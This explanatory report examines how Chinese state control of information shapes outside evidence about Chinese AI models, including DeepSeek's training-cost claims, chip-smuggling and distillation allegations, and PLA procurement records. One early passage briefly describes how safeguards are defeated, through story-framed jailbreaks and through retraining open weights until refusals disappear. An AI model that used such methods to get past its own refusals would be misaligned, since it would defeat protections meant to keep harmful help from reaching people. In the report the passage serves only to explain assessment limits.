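# State control of information and the evidence about AI developed in China

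## How state control of information affects what outsiders can learn about AI

Several developers of advanced AI models are based in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Chinese government censors publications, regulates online services and can stop people and goods from leaving the country. It can therefore shape the evidence that outsiders use to judge how capable and safe Chinese models are: company papers, official records, employees' accounts and outsiders' own tests.

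Other countries base policy on this evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that US companies can slow their work only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. A government may give up safety rules it could have kept if it overrates Chinese models, or miss a danger if it underrates them.

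### Weights, access and computing power

Current AI models consist mainly of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights can run, test and alter the model. Models whose developers publish the weights are called "open-weight", although the training data and training code usually stay private.

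Other developers keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can then still change the safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a user, or shut the system down. The developer loses all of these controls once someone has downloaded the weights.

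Testing a model through an API is very different from testing downloaded weights. Over an API, the developer can see a tester's questions and can change the model between tests. A tester who runs downloaded weights on their own machines has a fixed copy that the developer cannot monitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that people who defend computer networks run models this way.

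Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Anyone who has the model's weights can use a more thorough method and retrain the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, cites research in which such retraining disabled the safeguards. It adds that researchers still find it hard to measure reliably how robust a safeguard is.

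A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and the number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computing the model took. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months. Outsiders use such figures to judge what a developer had the resources to build. They cannot calculate the total from a model's weights alone, because the weights show the model's size but not how much data the developer trained it on.

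### What a safety assessor wants to know

An assessor has roughly five questions about a developer, and open weights help with some of them far more than with others.

- What can the model do? Anyone with the weights, or even with API access, can set it tasks and score the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models about one year behind the best closed ones, an estimate that rests on public tests.
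- How well do its safeguards hold? Outsiders can try jailbreaks and retraining. A failed attempt proves little, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.
- How did the developer train it? This covers the data, the amount of computing, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Here outsiders depend mostly on the company's own account.
- Which unreleased models does the company use internally? No outsider can test these. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, relays a press report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for the most serious risks and does not publish the results.
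- What has gone wrong? The evidence of an accident in training or testing sits in company logs, in the memories of staff, and perhaps in a report to the authorities.

### Where the state can act

A government can interfere with this evidence at three points: the sources, the AI system itself, and the outsider's access to it.

Outsiders can lose access to experts' posts, company publications and entire databases. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national cyber-identity system would greatly extend state control over citizens. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) recounts that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Z.ai kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had identified, but the ledger later disappeared from the company's website. The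 site now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. When procurement records and research databases are closed, outsiders lose whole classes of documents at once.

State control over an AI system changes what outsiders are measuring. Chinese law requires providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Wang reports that tests of major Chinese models have found systematic limits on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. A developer can train such limits into the weights, so that every copy has them. It can also place a filter on its servers, which won't affect tests run on downloaded weights.

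Access, the last of the three, covers weights, chips and sites. Outsiders currently have a good deal of access to Chinese weights because Chinese companies have chosen to publish so many. The Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* puts the share of derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that are built on Chinese ones at roughly 70%. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, says there that a major security incident could turn Beijing against open release, and that, judging by COVID-19, it would probably cut off access rather than share what had happened. Such a decision would affect only future models, since no government can recall weights that people abroad have already copied. Access to chips and sites is much more limited. To count the processors in a Chinese data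 centre or read a developer's logs, an inspector would need permission to enter the country and then the building.

State pressure on one source of evidence does not always damage the others. If the authorities silenced every engineer at a company, outsiders could still measure what its published model can do, but they would lose their best source of information about its unreleased models and its accidents.

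### False information and missing information

Outsiders can check a false claim more easily than they can interpret missing information. If a company announces a test score, others can compare it with their own results. When information is missing, readers tend to fill the gap with whatever they already believe. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found no published safety result for most Chinese model releases, but allowed that the companies could have run tests privately. From a missing result alone, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested.

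How much outsiders can learn from a company's silence depends on how likely the company was to publish good news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company publishes 80% of its good test results and 10% of its bad ones. It stays silent after 20% of good results and 90% of bad ones, so silence is four and a half times as likely after a bad result and should worry an outsider. Now suppose that any public talk of risk is politically awkward, and the company publishes 5% of its good results and none of its bad ones. Silence then follows 95% of good results and 100% of bad ones, so an outsider learns almost nothing from it. State control of information has this effect even where no official has hidden anything alarming, because it leads careful companies to stay silent too, and outsiders can't tell them from careless ones.

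Silence also has more than one cause. State censorship often leaves a trace, such as an archived copy of a deleted page, but self-censorship leaves none because the page was never written. Wang writes that Chinese technology founders have learned caution from cases like that of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who withdrew from public view for years after he criticised financial regulators. She partly attributes the lack of public debate about AI risk in China to this kind of fear, while Lily Kuo, in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), also points to culture and to confidence that the state could simply switch off a dangerous system.

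Ordinary commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn, and US companies practise it too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. DeepSeek received 32 and Alibaba 26, both low scores for companies that publish weights. The US companies xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. OpenAI and Google received no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed their criteria between the two years.

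Chinese companies that hide their training data are acting much as their US competitors do, so outsiders need further evidence before blaming the state. A fair comparison would check, topic by topic, whether Chinese companies disclose less than companies elsewhere. In the Stanford index, US companies scored higher on average than non-US companies, mostly because they disclosed more about usage, effects after release, and accountability. But the index covered only four non-US companies, including the French developer Mistral, so it is weak evidence about China.

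Some errors come from outsiders themselves. Qian finds that commentators often mistake the ambitions stated in Chinese policy documents for achievements. They also mistake resources for capabilities. For example, some people infer that China has an advantage in AI because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian responds that Chinese developers lack the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful computing.

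### A test case from economics

Economists have faced the same problem with official growth figures for much longer. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares the growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that governments report with the growth in night-time light that satellites record. Night-time light is a good outside check because places become brighter as their economies grow, and governments cannot easily fake the satellite data.

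His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He took the light from US military weather satellites, the GDP figures from the World Bank, and the classification of governments from Freedom House, an organisation that rates political freedom. The quantity of interest is an elasticity: the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1% change in light. In simplified form:

- in democracies, reported growth = β × growth in light
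- in autocracies, reported growth = (β + δ) × growth in light

If every government reported honestly and light followed the economy in the same way everywhere, δ would be zero. Martinez found that δ is positive, meaning that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in an autocracy than in a democracy. He estimates the ratio (β + δ)/β, which measures the exaggeration, at about 1.35, an overstatement of about 35%.

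The 35% is a proportion of the true growth rate, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 1.35 × 4% = 5.4%. Over ten years, growth of 4% a year makes an economy 48% larger, while 5.4% a year would make it 69% larger. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy, in *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), that official figures put only five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period, compared with ten after his correction.

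The main objection is that honest autocracies might have economies that add less light for each unit of output, in which case the method would wrongly count a difference in economic structure as exaggeration. *ReGNL* (2022), a paper that uses night lights to predict GDP, cites work in which the relation between growth in light and growth in GDP differed significantly from region to region. It also describes a study that got poor results for China and attributed them partly to migration within the country and partly to saturated sensors. A saturated sensor cannot register that a bright city has become brighter, so real growth there would look like exaggeration.

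Martinez's first reply is that the gap between autocracies and democracies remains when he accounts for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* His second reply, which is harder to explain away, is that the gap follows a pattern that a difference in street lighting would not produce. It widens where a government has more reason to exaggerate or faces fewer constraints, and it varies across the components of GDP. The inflation is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no third party can check, and does not appear in trade figures, which other countries also record.

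The replies make a good case that autocracies exaggerate growth, but a weaker case for the exact figure. *ReGNL* cites an estimate that most authoritarian governments inflate growth by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. An average for autocracies also cannot be applied to a single country. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to decide how much weight to give each Chinese economic indicator, and its results were consistent with growth higher than the official rate. False figures can also come from local officials, and a ministry that relies on their reports may itself be misinformed. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares light with the GDP that Chinese cities report, and its checks include documented cases of falsification by local officials.

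### Measures that the author of a claim does not control

The best test of a claim uses a measure that the person making the claim does not control. VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* gives a more exact condition, which is that the errors in the outside measure must be unrelated to the errors in the official one. Two measures that share an error will agree even when both are wrong. If an evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, with questions the developer supplied, a score that matches the developer's confirms very little. Running downloaded weights on fresh questions comes much closer to an independent measure.

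The method requires an independent measure, but the outsider must also know how that measure relates to the thing in question, as the dispute over light shows. If a jailbreak test fails to break a model, the model may have strong safeguards or the tester may be unskilled, and the tester's independence from the developer is not enough to determine which.

The uneven pattern in the GDP figures suggests which claims about AI deserve the most suspicion. Martinez studied governments and national accounts, so applying his result to AI companies is an analogy, but the incentive is similar. Thousands of people can rerun a test on an open-weight model, so a developer that inflates the score risks quick exposure. Outsiders have no comparable way to check its statements about training costs, internal tests and the absence of accidents. They can examine a Chinese model with published weights more closely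 in some respects than a US model available only through an API. For claims that outsiders cannot test directly, however, the US developer still faces scrutiny from a free press and an independent legislature, the two checks that Martinez names as missing in autocracies.

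## DeepSeek's stated training cost and how outsiders checked it

The best-known claim about training costs comes from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company. When it released its V3 model in December 2024, it put the training cost at about $5.6 million in the accompanying paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The figure matters for US policy because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI. If a company can train a model close to the best with so little computing power, the restrictions achieve less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) draws that conclusion from V3, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

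### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek based its cost figure on GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most developers use for training, and a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek used the H800, which the US company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's better chips to China in October 2022. The US government extended the restrictions to the H800 in 2023.

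| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which shapes how the model answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the dollar total is the chip-hours used multiplied by that price, not an amount DeepSeek paid. At $3 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

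DeepSeek also wrote that the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Many people who repeated the number omitted this qualification. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025), for instance, gives $6 million as the cost of training DeepSeek and compares it with the cost of training GPT-4 or Claude 3.

DeepSeek's reported figures are consistent with each other. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips would need 54 days for that, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. This consistency rules out an arithmetic error but not fabrication, since anyone inventing the figures would also have made them add up.

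### Whether the stated hours were enough

A better test compares the hours with the amount of computing that the model needed. The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that each parameter, or weight, in the model takes part in for each token. About two occur when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more occur when training corrects the prediction.

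Only active parameters count. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a small selection of its parts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The calculation then takes three steps:

- **Compute needed:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **Compute available:** an H800 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Over 2.788 million hours of 3,600 seconds each, that allows about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
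- **Implied utilisation:** 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33%.

On these figures, DeepSeek's chips did about a third of the work they could have done at full speed. No large training run gets near full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* gives the training time of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, 11 times V3's figure, and rates its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, roughly 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's chips therefore did not have to do much more computation per hour than Meta's. Most of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token, a feature of V3 that anyone can confirm by inspecting its weights.

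DeepSeek faced one difficulty that Meta did not, because the H800 exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly than the H100. In V3's training, communication between chips took about as long as computation, so chips that did the two in turn would have sat idle about half the time. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that runs both at the same time, and they described it in enough detail for other engineers to judge it. They also reported that they never had to repeat part of the run, but outsiders cannot check this.

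#### The effect of 8-bit training

The 33% utilisation estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits, which in theory doubles a chip's speed, and kept higher precision for sensitive parts of the model. If all the work had been in 8 bits, the chips could have performed about 19.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same hours, and the implied utilisation would fall to 17%. The proper figure is between 17% and 33%.

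Lower utilisation makes the claim easier to believe, because the chips needed to reach a smaller share of their maximum speed, but it also makes the test less able to detect an understatement. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens as it declared, the stated hours would imply 66% of the 16-bit maximum, which would look suspicious, but only 33% of the 8-bit maximum, which would not. A tenfold understatement would fail the test on either basis, because the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed.

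#### How independent the test is

Outsiders can read the number of active parameters from the published weights, but only DeepSeek has reported the number of training tokens and the computing hours. The test shows that the stated hours would have been enough to train the model as described, but it cannot show that DeepSeek used no more. A company that wasted half its computing time could report only the productive half and still pass the test.

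A more recent calculation has the same weakness. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. He uses the same formula, assumes 35% utilisation, and relies on a token count that only DeepSeek can know. The result also depends heavily on the length of the run. At 35% utilisation, V3 would have needed about 2,600 chips for a six-week run or about 1,800 for a 60-day run.

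An outsider could test DeepSeek's stated training speed without repeating the whole run. The claimed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens is about 1,500 tokens per chip per second. Renting 2,048 similar chips for an hour would cost about $4,100 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Matching the software would be harder, because DeepSeek's engineers built their own framework to train V3, and a tester would have to write one as good. A successful test would confirm only the training speed, and outsiders would still have to rely on DeepSeek for the total number of hours.

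### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Even if every hour in the table is correct, the figure covers a small part of the cost of building a model like V3. It excludes failed designs, data collection and researchers' salaries.

DeepSeek's paper describes one of the excluded experiments. Before committing to 8-bit training, the company tried it on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens, and found that the error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. The larger model was similar in size to DeepSeek's previous model, V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. At V3's rate, a run of that size takes about 100,000 GPU-hours and costs about $200,000. A comparison needs two runs, so DeepSeek probably spent around $400,000 testing this one design decision.

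Buying chips costs far more than renting them for two months. At an assumed round price of $30,000 per H800, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million, 11 times the stated training cost. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. V3's low cost is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek was short of money.

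Outsiders know much less about how many chips DeepSeek owns. A published model can help them estimate the size of the run that produced it, but not how many chips DeepSeek used for other experiments or for serving customers. DePue thinks that the Chinese developers he studied have probably spent billions of dollars on export-controlled chips. He extrapolates this from their final training runs, not from a count of their hardware.

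The table also omits the cost of training the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 during post-training. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training seem far too few to include that training, judging by the cost DeepSeek later gave for R1.

### R1 and peer review

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 in September 2025. At that time DeepSeek also gave a training cost of $294,000, with most of the training done on H800 chips, according to *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) in the Russian trade publication CNews.

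At $2 an hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 GPU-hours, or about three days on a cluster the size of V3's, which is plausible for the reasoning stage alone. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained base, so training R1 from scratch would cost $294,000 plus the cost of V3, a little under $6 million in total, before any of the excluded expenses.

Peer review is a limited check on a claim like this. Independent experts read the paper, look for gaps and contradictions, and can insist that the authors explain their methods, but they do not normally enter a data centre or inspect invoices and machine logs. The review gives good reason to take R1's training method seriously, though the $294,000 figure is still DeepSeek's own calculation.

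### Allegations about smuggled chips

If DeepSeek had secretly used better chips than it declared, its cost claims would be less credible. The most detailed allegations concern V3's successor, V4. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to ship to China.

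In PhoneArena's account of the allegation, buyers ordered the chips for "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, then took the equipment apart and sent it to China disguised as other goods. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such a scheme, that the idea seemed far-fetched, and that it follows up every tip. PhoneArena also reports, without giving a source, that DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training its next model on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C.

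In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official repeated to Reuters the main allegation, that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the company would probably remove the technical signs of their use. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

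Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. Readers could not judge the claim at the time because the official was anonymous and the evidence was secret. The administration also had a policy interest in the subject, since it had to decide whether DeepSeek could buy another Nvidia chip, the H200.

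### Traces of the chips in the weights

Nine months later, DePue published evidence that others can examine. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of that arrangement survive training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for any that reproduce the traces in published weights.

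With so many combinations, some will match by luck. He calculates that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations (sigma) above random variation. For the six Chinese models he links to Blackwell chips, the strongest evidence ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware.

V3 matches Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H800. This is consistent with DeepSeek's account but does not confirm it, because the H100 and H200 leave the same trace, and the United States had already barred the H100 from export to China. The H800 and H100 have the same top speed, so which one DeepSeek used does not affect the compute calculation, but it does bear on whether DeepSeek told the truth about its hardware. DeepSeek's engineers put great effort into working around slow connections between chips,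 which is some evidence for the H800, because a team with H100s would have had less need to do so.

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, in April 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. This time, both models match Blackwell chips. For V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative he had found, a specially configured AMD chip. He considers that alternative very unlikely for V4-Pro. The US official had predicted that DeepSeek would try to remove the signs of its hardware, but this one remained.

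These matches identify the chips that created V4's starting numbers. Barik explains in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that a developer could generate those numbers on one machine and train the model on others. But it would be odd to obtain scarce Blackwell chips and use them only for this brief first step, so DeepSeek more likely trained V4 on them too.

DePue's estimate of the number of chips is much less precise. If DeepSeek did train V4-Pro on Blackwell chips, he thinks it needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them, but he considers anything from 750 to 6,000 possible. At roughly $70,000 per chip, the price he uses, his best estimate implies chips worth $140 million to $175 million.

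The weights do not show where the chips were. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a foreign data centre, in which case DeepSeek may have broken no export law. Chinese companies often rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, says in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that US controls limit where a chip is shipped rather than who uses it. DePue's evidence supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but the claims about Inner Mongolia and smuggling still rest on press reports and an unnamed official.

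Nvidia's earlier statement that it had seen no evidence is no longer a good reason to dismiss the allegation. In December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the company's long-standing position. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, reach a similar conclusion about smuggling from trade statistics. Neither Huang's testimony nor the trade statistics concern DeepSeek in particular.

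DePue's method may also become less reliable now that he has published it, because a developer that wants to hide its chips could generate the starting numbers on older hardware. A match to Hopper would then be weaker evidence that the developer had used nothing newer, though a match to Blackwell would still be informative.

### The distillation allegations

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. The official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 similarly said that V4 had probably relied on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's V3 paper describes a different case, distillation from the company's own R1 model. Reuters describes distillation as using an older model to judge a newer model's answers, so the allegation may cover grading as well as copying.

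If DeepSeek used distillation, it benefited from work that a US company had paid for. The $5.6 million would then understate what it costs to reach V3's level without a stronger model to learn from, even if DeepSeek reported every GPU-hour honestly. A government that used the figure to judge how quickly China could advance alone would overestimate its speed.

The best evidence for these allegations is in the US companies' own logs, which record who sent requests to their models and the answers they received. The logs are outside China, so the Chinese government cannot alter or delete them. But the public cannot inspect them either, and the companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from DeepSeek's weights, because a model that writes like ChatGPT may have learned from answers its developer collected from OpenAI's servers or from the large amount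 of ChatGPT text that people have posted online.

An independent auditor could make the allegations more credible without publishing customers' data. The auditor could check whether the suspicious accounts belonged to DeepSeek, which is difficult if someone used false names or resellers, and whether their requests looked like an attempt to collect training material. But the logs would show only what the accounts received. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not published, to establish that it trained a model on those answers.

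## Chinese procurement records and the closing of research databases

DeepSeek wrote its V3 paper for readers around the world. Researchers also learn about Chinese AI from documents that Chinese organisations write for domestic readers, such as tenders, contract awards, company registrations, job advertisements, patents and theses. Many of the people who write these documents have a practical reason to be accurate. For example, a military unit that misdescribes its needs in a tender will get bids for the wrong product.

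### Military contracts as evidence

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its purchases because it wants companies to bid. It opened a procurement website partly to help private firms enter the defence market, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has used such notices in several studies of military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined contract awards. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined requests for bids.

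| Study | Documents | Period | Number related to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Equipment contracts | April to November 2020 | 343 |
| McFaul and colleagues | Contract awards | January 2023 to December 2024 | 2,857 |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for bids | January 2023 to December 2024 | More than 9,000 |

Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 66,207 notices from the PLA and state-owned defence companies, and narrowed them down in steps:

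- 21,086 notices announced contracts for equipment, including software.
- 18,354 of these were public. The rest were confidential or secret.
- 523 had a title with at least one of 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" or "algorithm".
- 343 remained after the researchers removed contracts that had little to do with AI. The keyword "learning", for instance, had also picked up contracts for military education.

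About a third of the keyword matches were therefore false. The researchers could remove those, but they couldn't count AI purchases whose titles contained no keyword. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a purchase that a search of titles would probably miss. In late 2022, a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract that also required four Nvidia workstations.

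Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% appeared on US export-control or sanctions lists.

#### The spending estimate

Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They took the share of public contracts that concerned AI and applied it to the PLA's whole equipment budget:

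1.9% × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion

The contracts add up to far less than the estimate, more than nine-tenths of which is extrapolation. Those with a stated price averaged $240,000, so 343 contracts at that price would cost about $82 million over eight months, or a little over $120 million a year.

The researchers call $1.6 billion a minimum, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and much AI spending goes to research rather than equipment. But the 1.9% figure is AI's share of the number of contracts, and its share of spending could be smaller. Warships and fighter aircraft take up a large part of any major power's equipment budget, and the researchers think their data miss programmes of that size.

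#### What secret purchasing leaves out

About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were confidential or secret. The proportion was 13% for notices naming the winner of a competitive bid and 52% for notices setting out a requirement. Outsiders therefore see the smallest share of the notices in which the PLA describes technology it lacks. Some purchases may not appear even in a classified notice, so the share of purchasing hidden from outsiders is probably larger than these figures.

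The later studies have the same limitation. They are good evidence about small purchases and experiments, but provide very little about the largest programmes. McFaul and colleagues found prices for 2,090 of their 2,857 contracts. Those prices totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among more than 9,000 documents.

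#### Growth, suppliers and use

McFaul and colleagues sorted their notices with keywords and, separately, with a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. They counted services as well as equipment, and included data collection and processing. Because the definitions differ, their 1,039 awards for May to December 2023 can hardly be compared with the 2020 total, which was about a third as large for a period of the same length.

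In the paper's data, the number of awards rose to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the paper gives 16%. The PLA may have bought more AI or published more of its purchases.

Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or defence research institutions. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues relied on the companies' own disclosures and think many of these companies have hidden or informal ties to the state.

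Requests for bids give more technical detail than contract awards. PLA units asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, for software to make and detect deepfakes, and for DeepSeek's models. Many requests specified delivery within three to six months, which suggests that the units were seeking prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the products worked or entered service.

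WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announces an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records, over 540 of which name particular chip models. The Wire China notes that such records do not establish whether restricted hardware reached the military, although WireScreen's title says the PLA has acquired the chips.

### How access narrowed

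In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued final rules requiring a security review before companies export certain data. The rules took effect on 1 September, and that month Wind, China's largest financial data provider, began to block users outside mainland China from some data, including home sales. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023) bases this account on unnamed sources, who had heard from Wind's sales staff that the CAC or its rules were the reason.

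Wind later also blocked details of companies' shareholders and ultimate owners. But Bloomberg contacted more than 10 overseas users who could still see everything except the company registry and had no trouble renewing their subscriptions, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Two specialised company registers, Qichacha and Tianyancha, became unavailable to most foreign users.

The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) is the main database of Chinese scholarship. It holds more than 90% of the scholarly work published in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). From 1 April 2023, CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), an appeal to the company by librarians.

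The suspension may not have been uniform. HKBU Library told readers in Hong Kong that theses would stay available and that the suspension would probably last three to six months (*Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023*, 2023).

Students' theses can be unexpectedly important. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that scientists in India relied on a 2013 Chinese master's thesis they had found on CNKI for a 2020 paper on the origins of COVID-19.

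#### The anti-espionage law and the raids

In April 2023 Chinese lawmakers revised the anti-espionage law to cover all documents, data, materials and articles related to national security, a term they did not define. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that using publicly available information could now count as a violation. He argued that the government should remove data it considers sensitive instead of leaving foreigners to guess.

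The authorities also acted against firms that investigate Chinese companies for foreign clients. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, a US due-diligence firm, and detained five local employees. The foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of unlawful business operations. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company. The authorities raided Mintz before lawmakers passed the revised law, so they did not need its new wording to act.

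#### Official series that stopped

Shih also said that researchers have to find substitutes when officials cancel a data series. The China Project notes that Chinese agencies had occasionally stopped publishing data long before 2023. One example that affects military research is the defence white paper, which sets out the government's military policy. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted nine between 2000 and 2019. No newer one had appeared by July 2026, when *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris 2026) surveyed the available sources.

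### The reported motive

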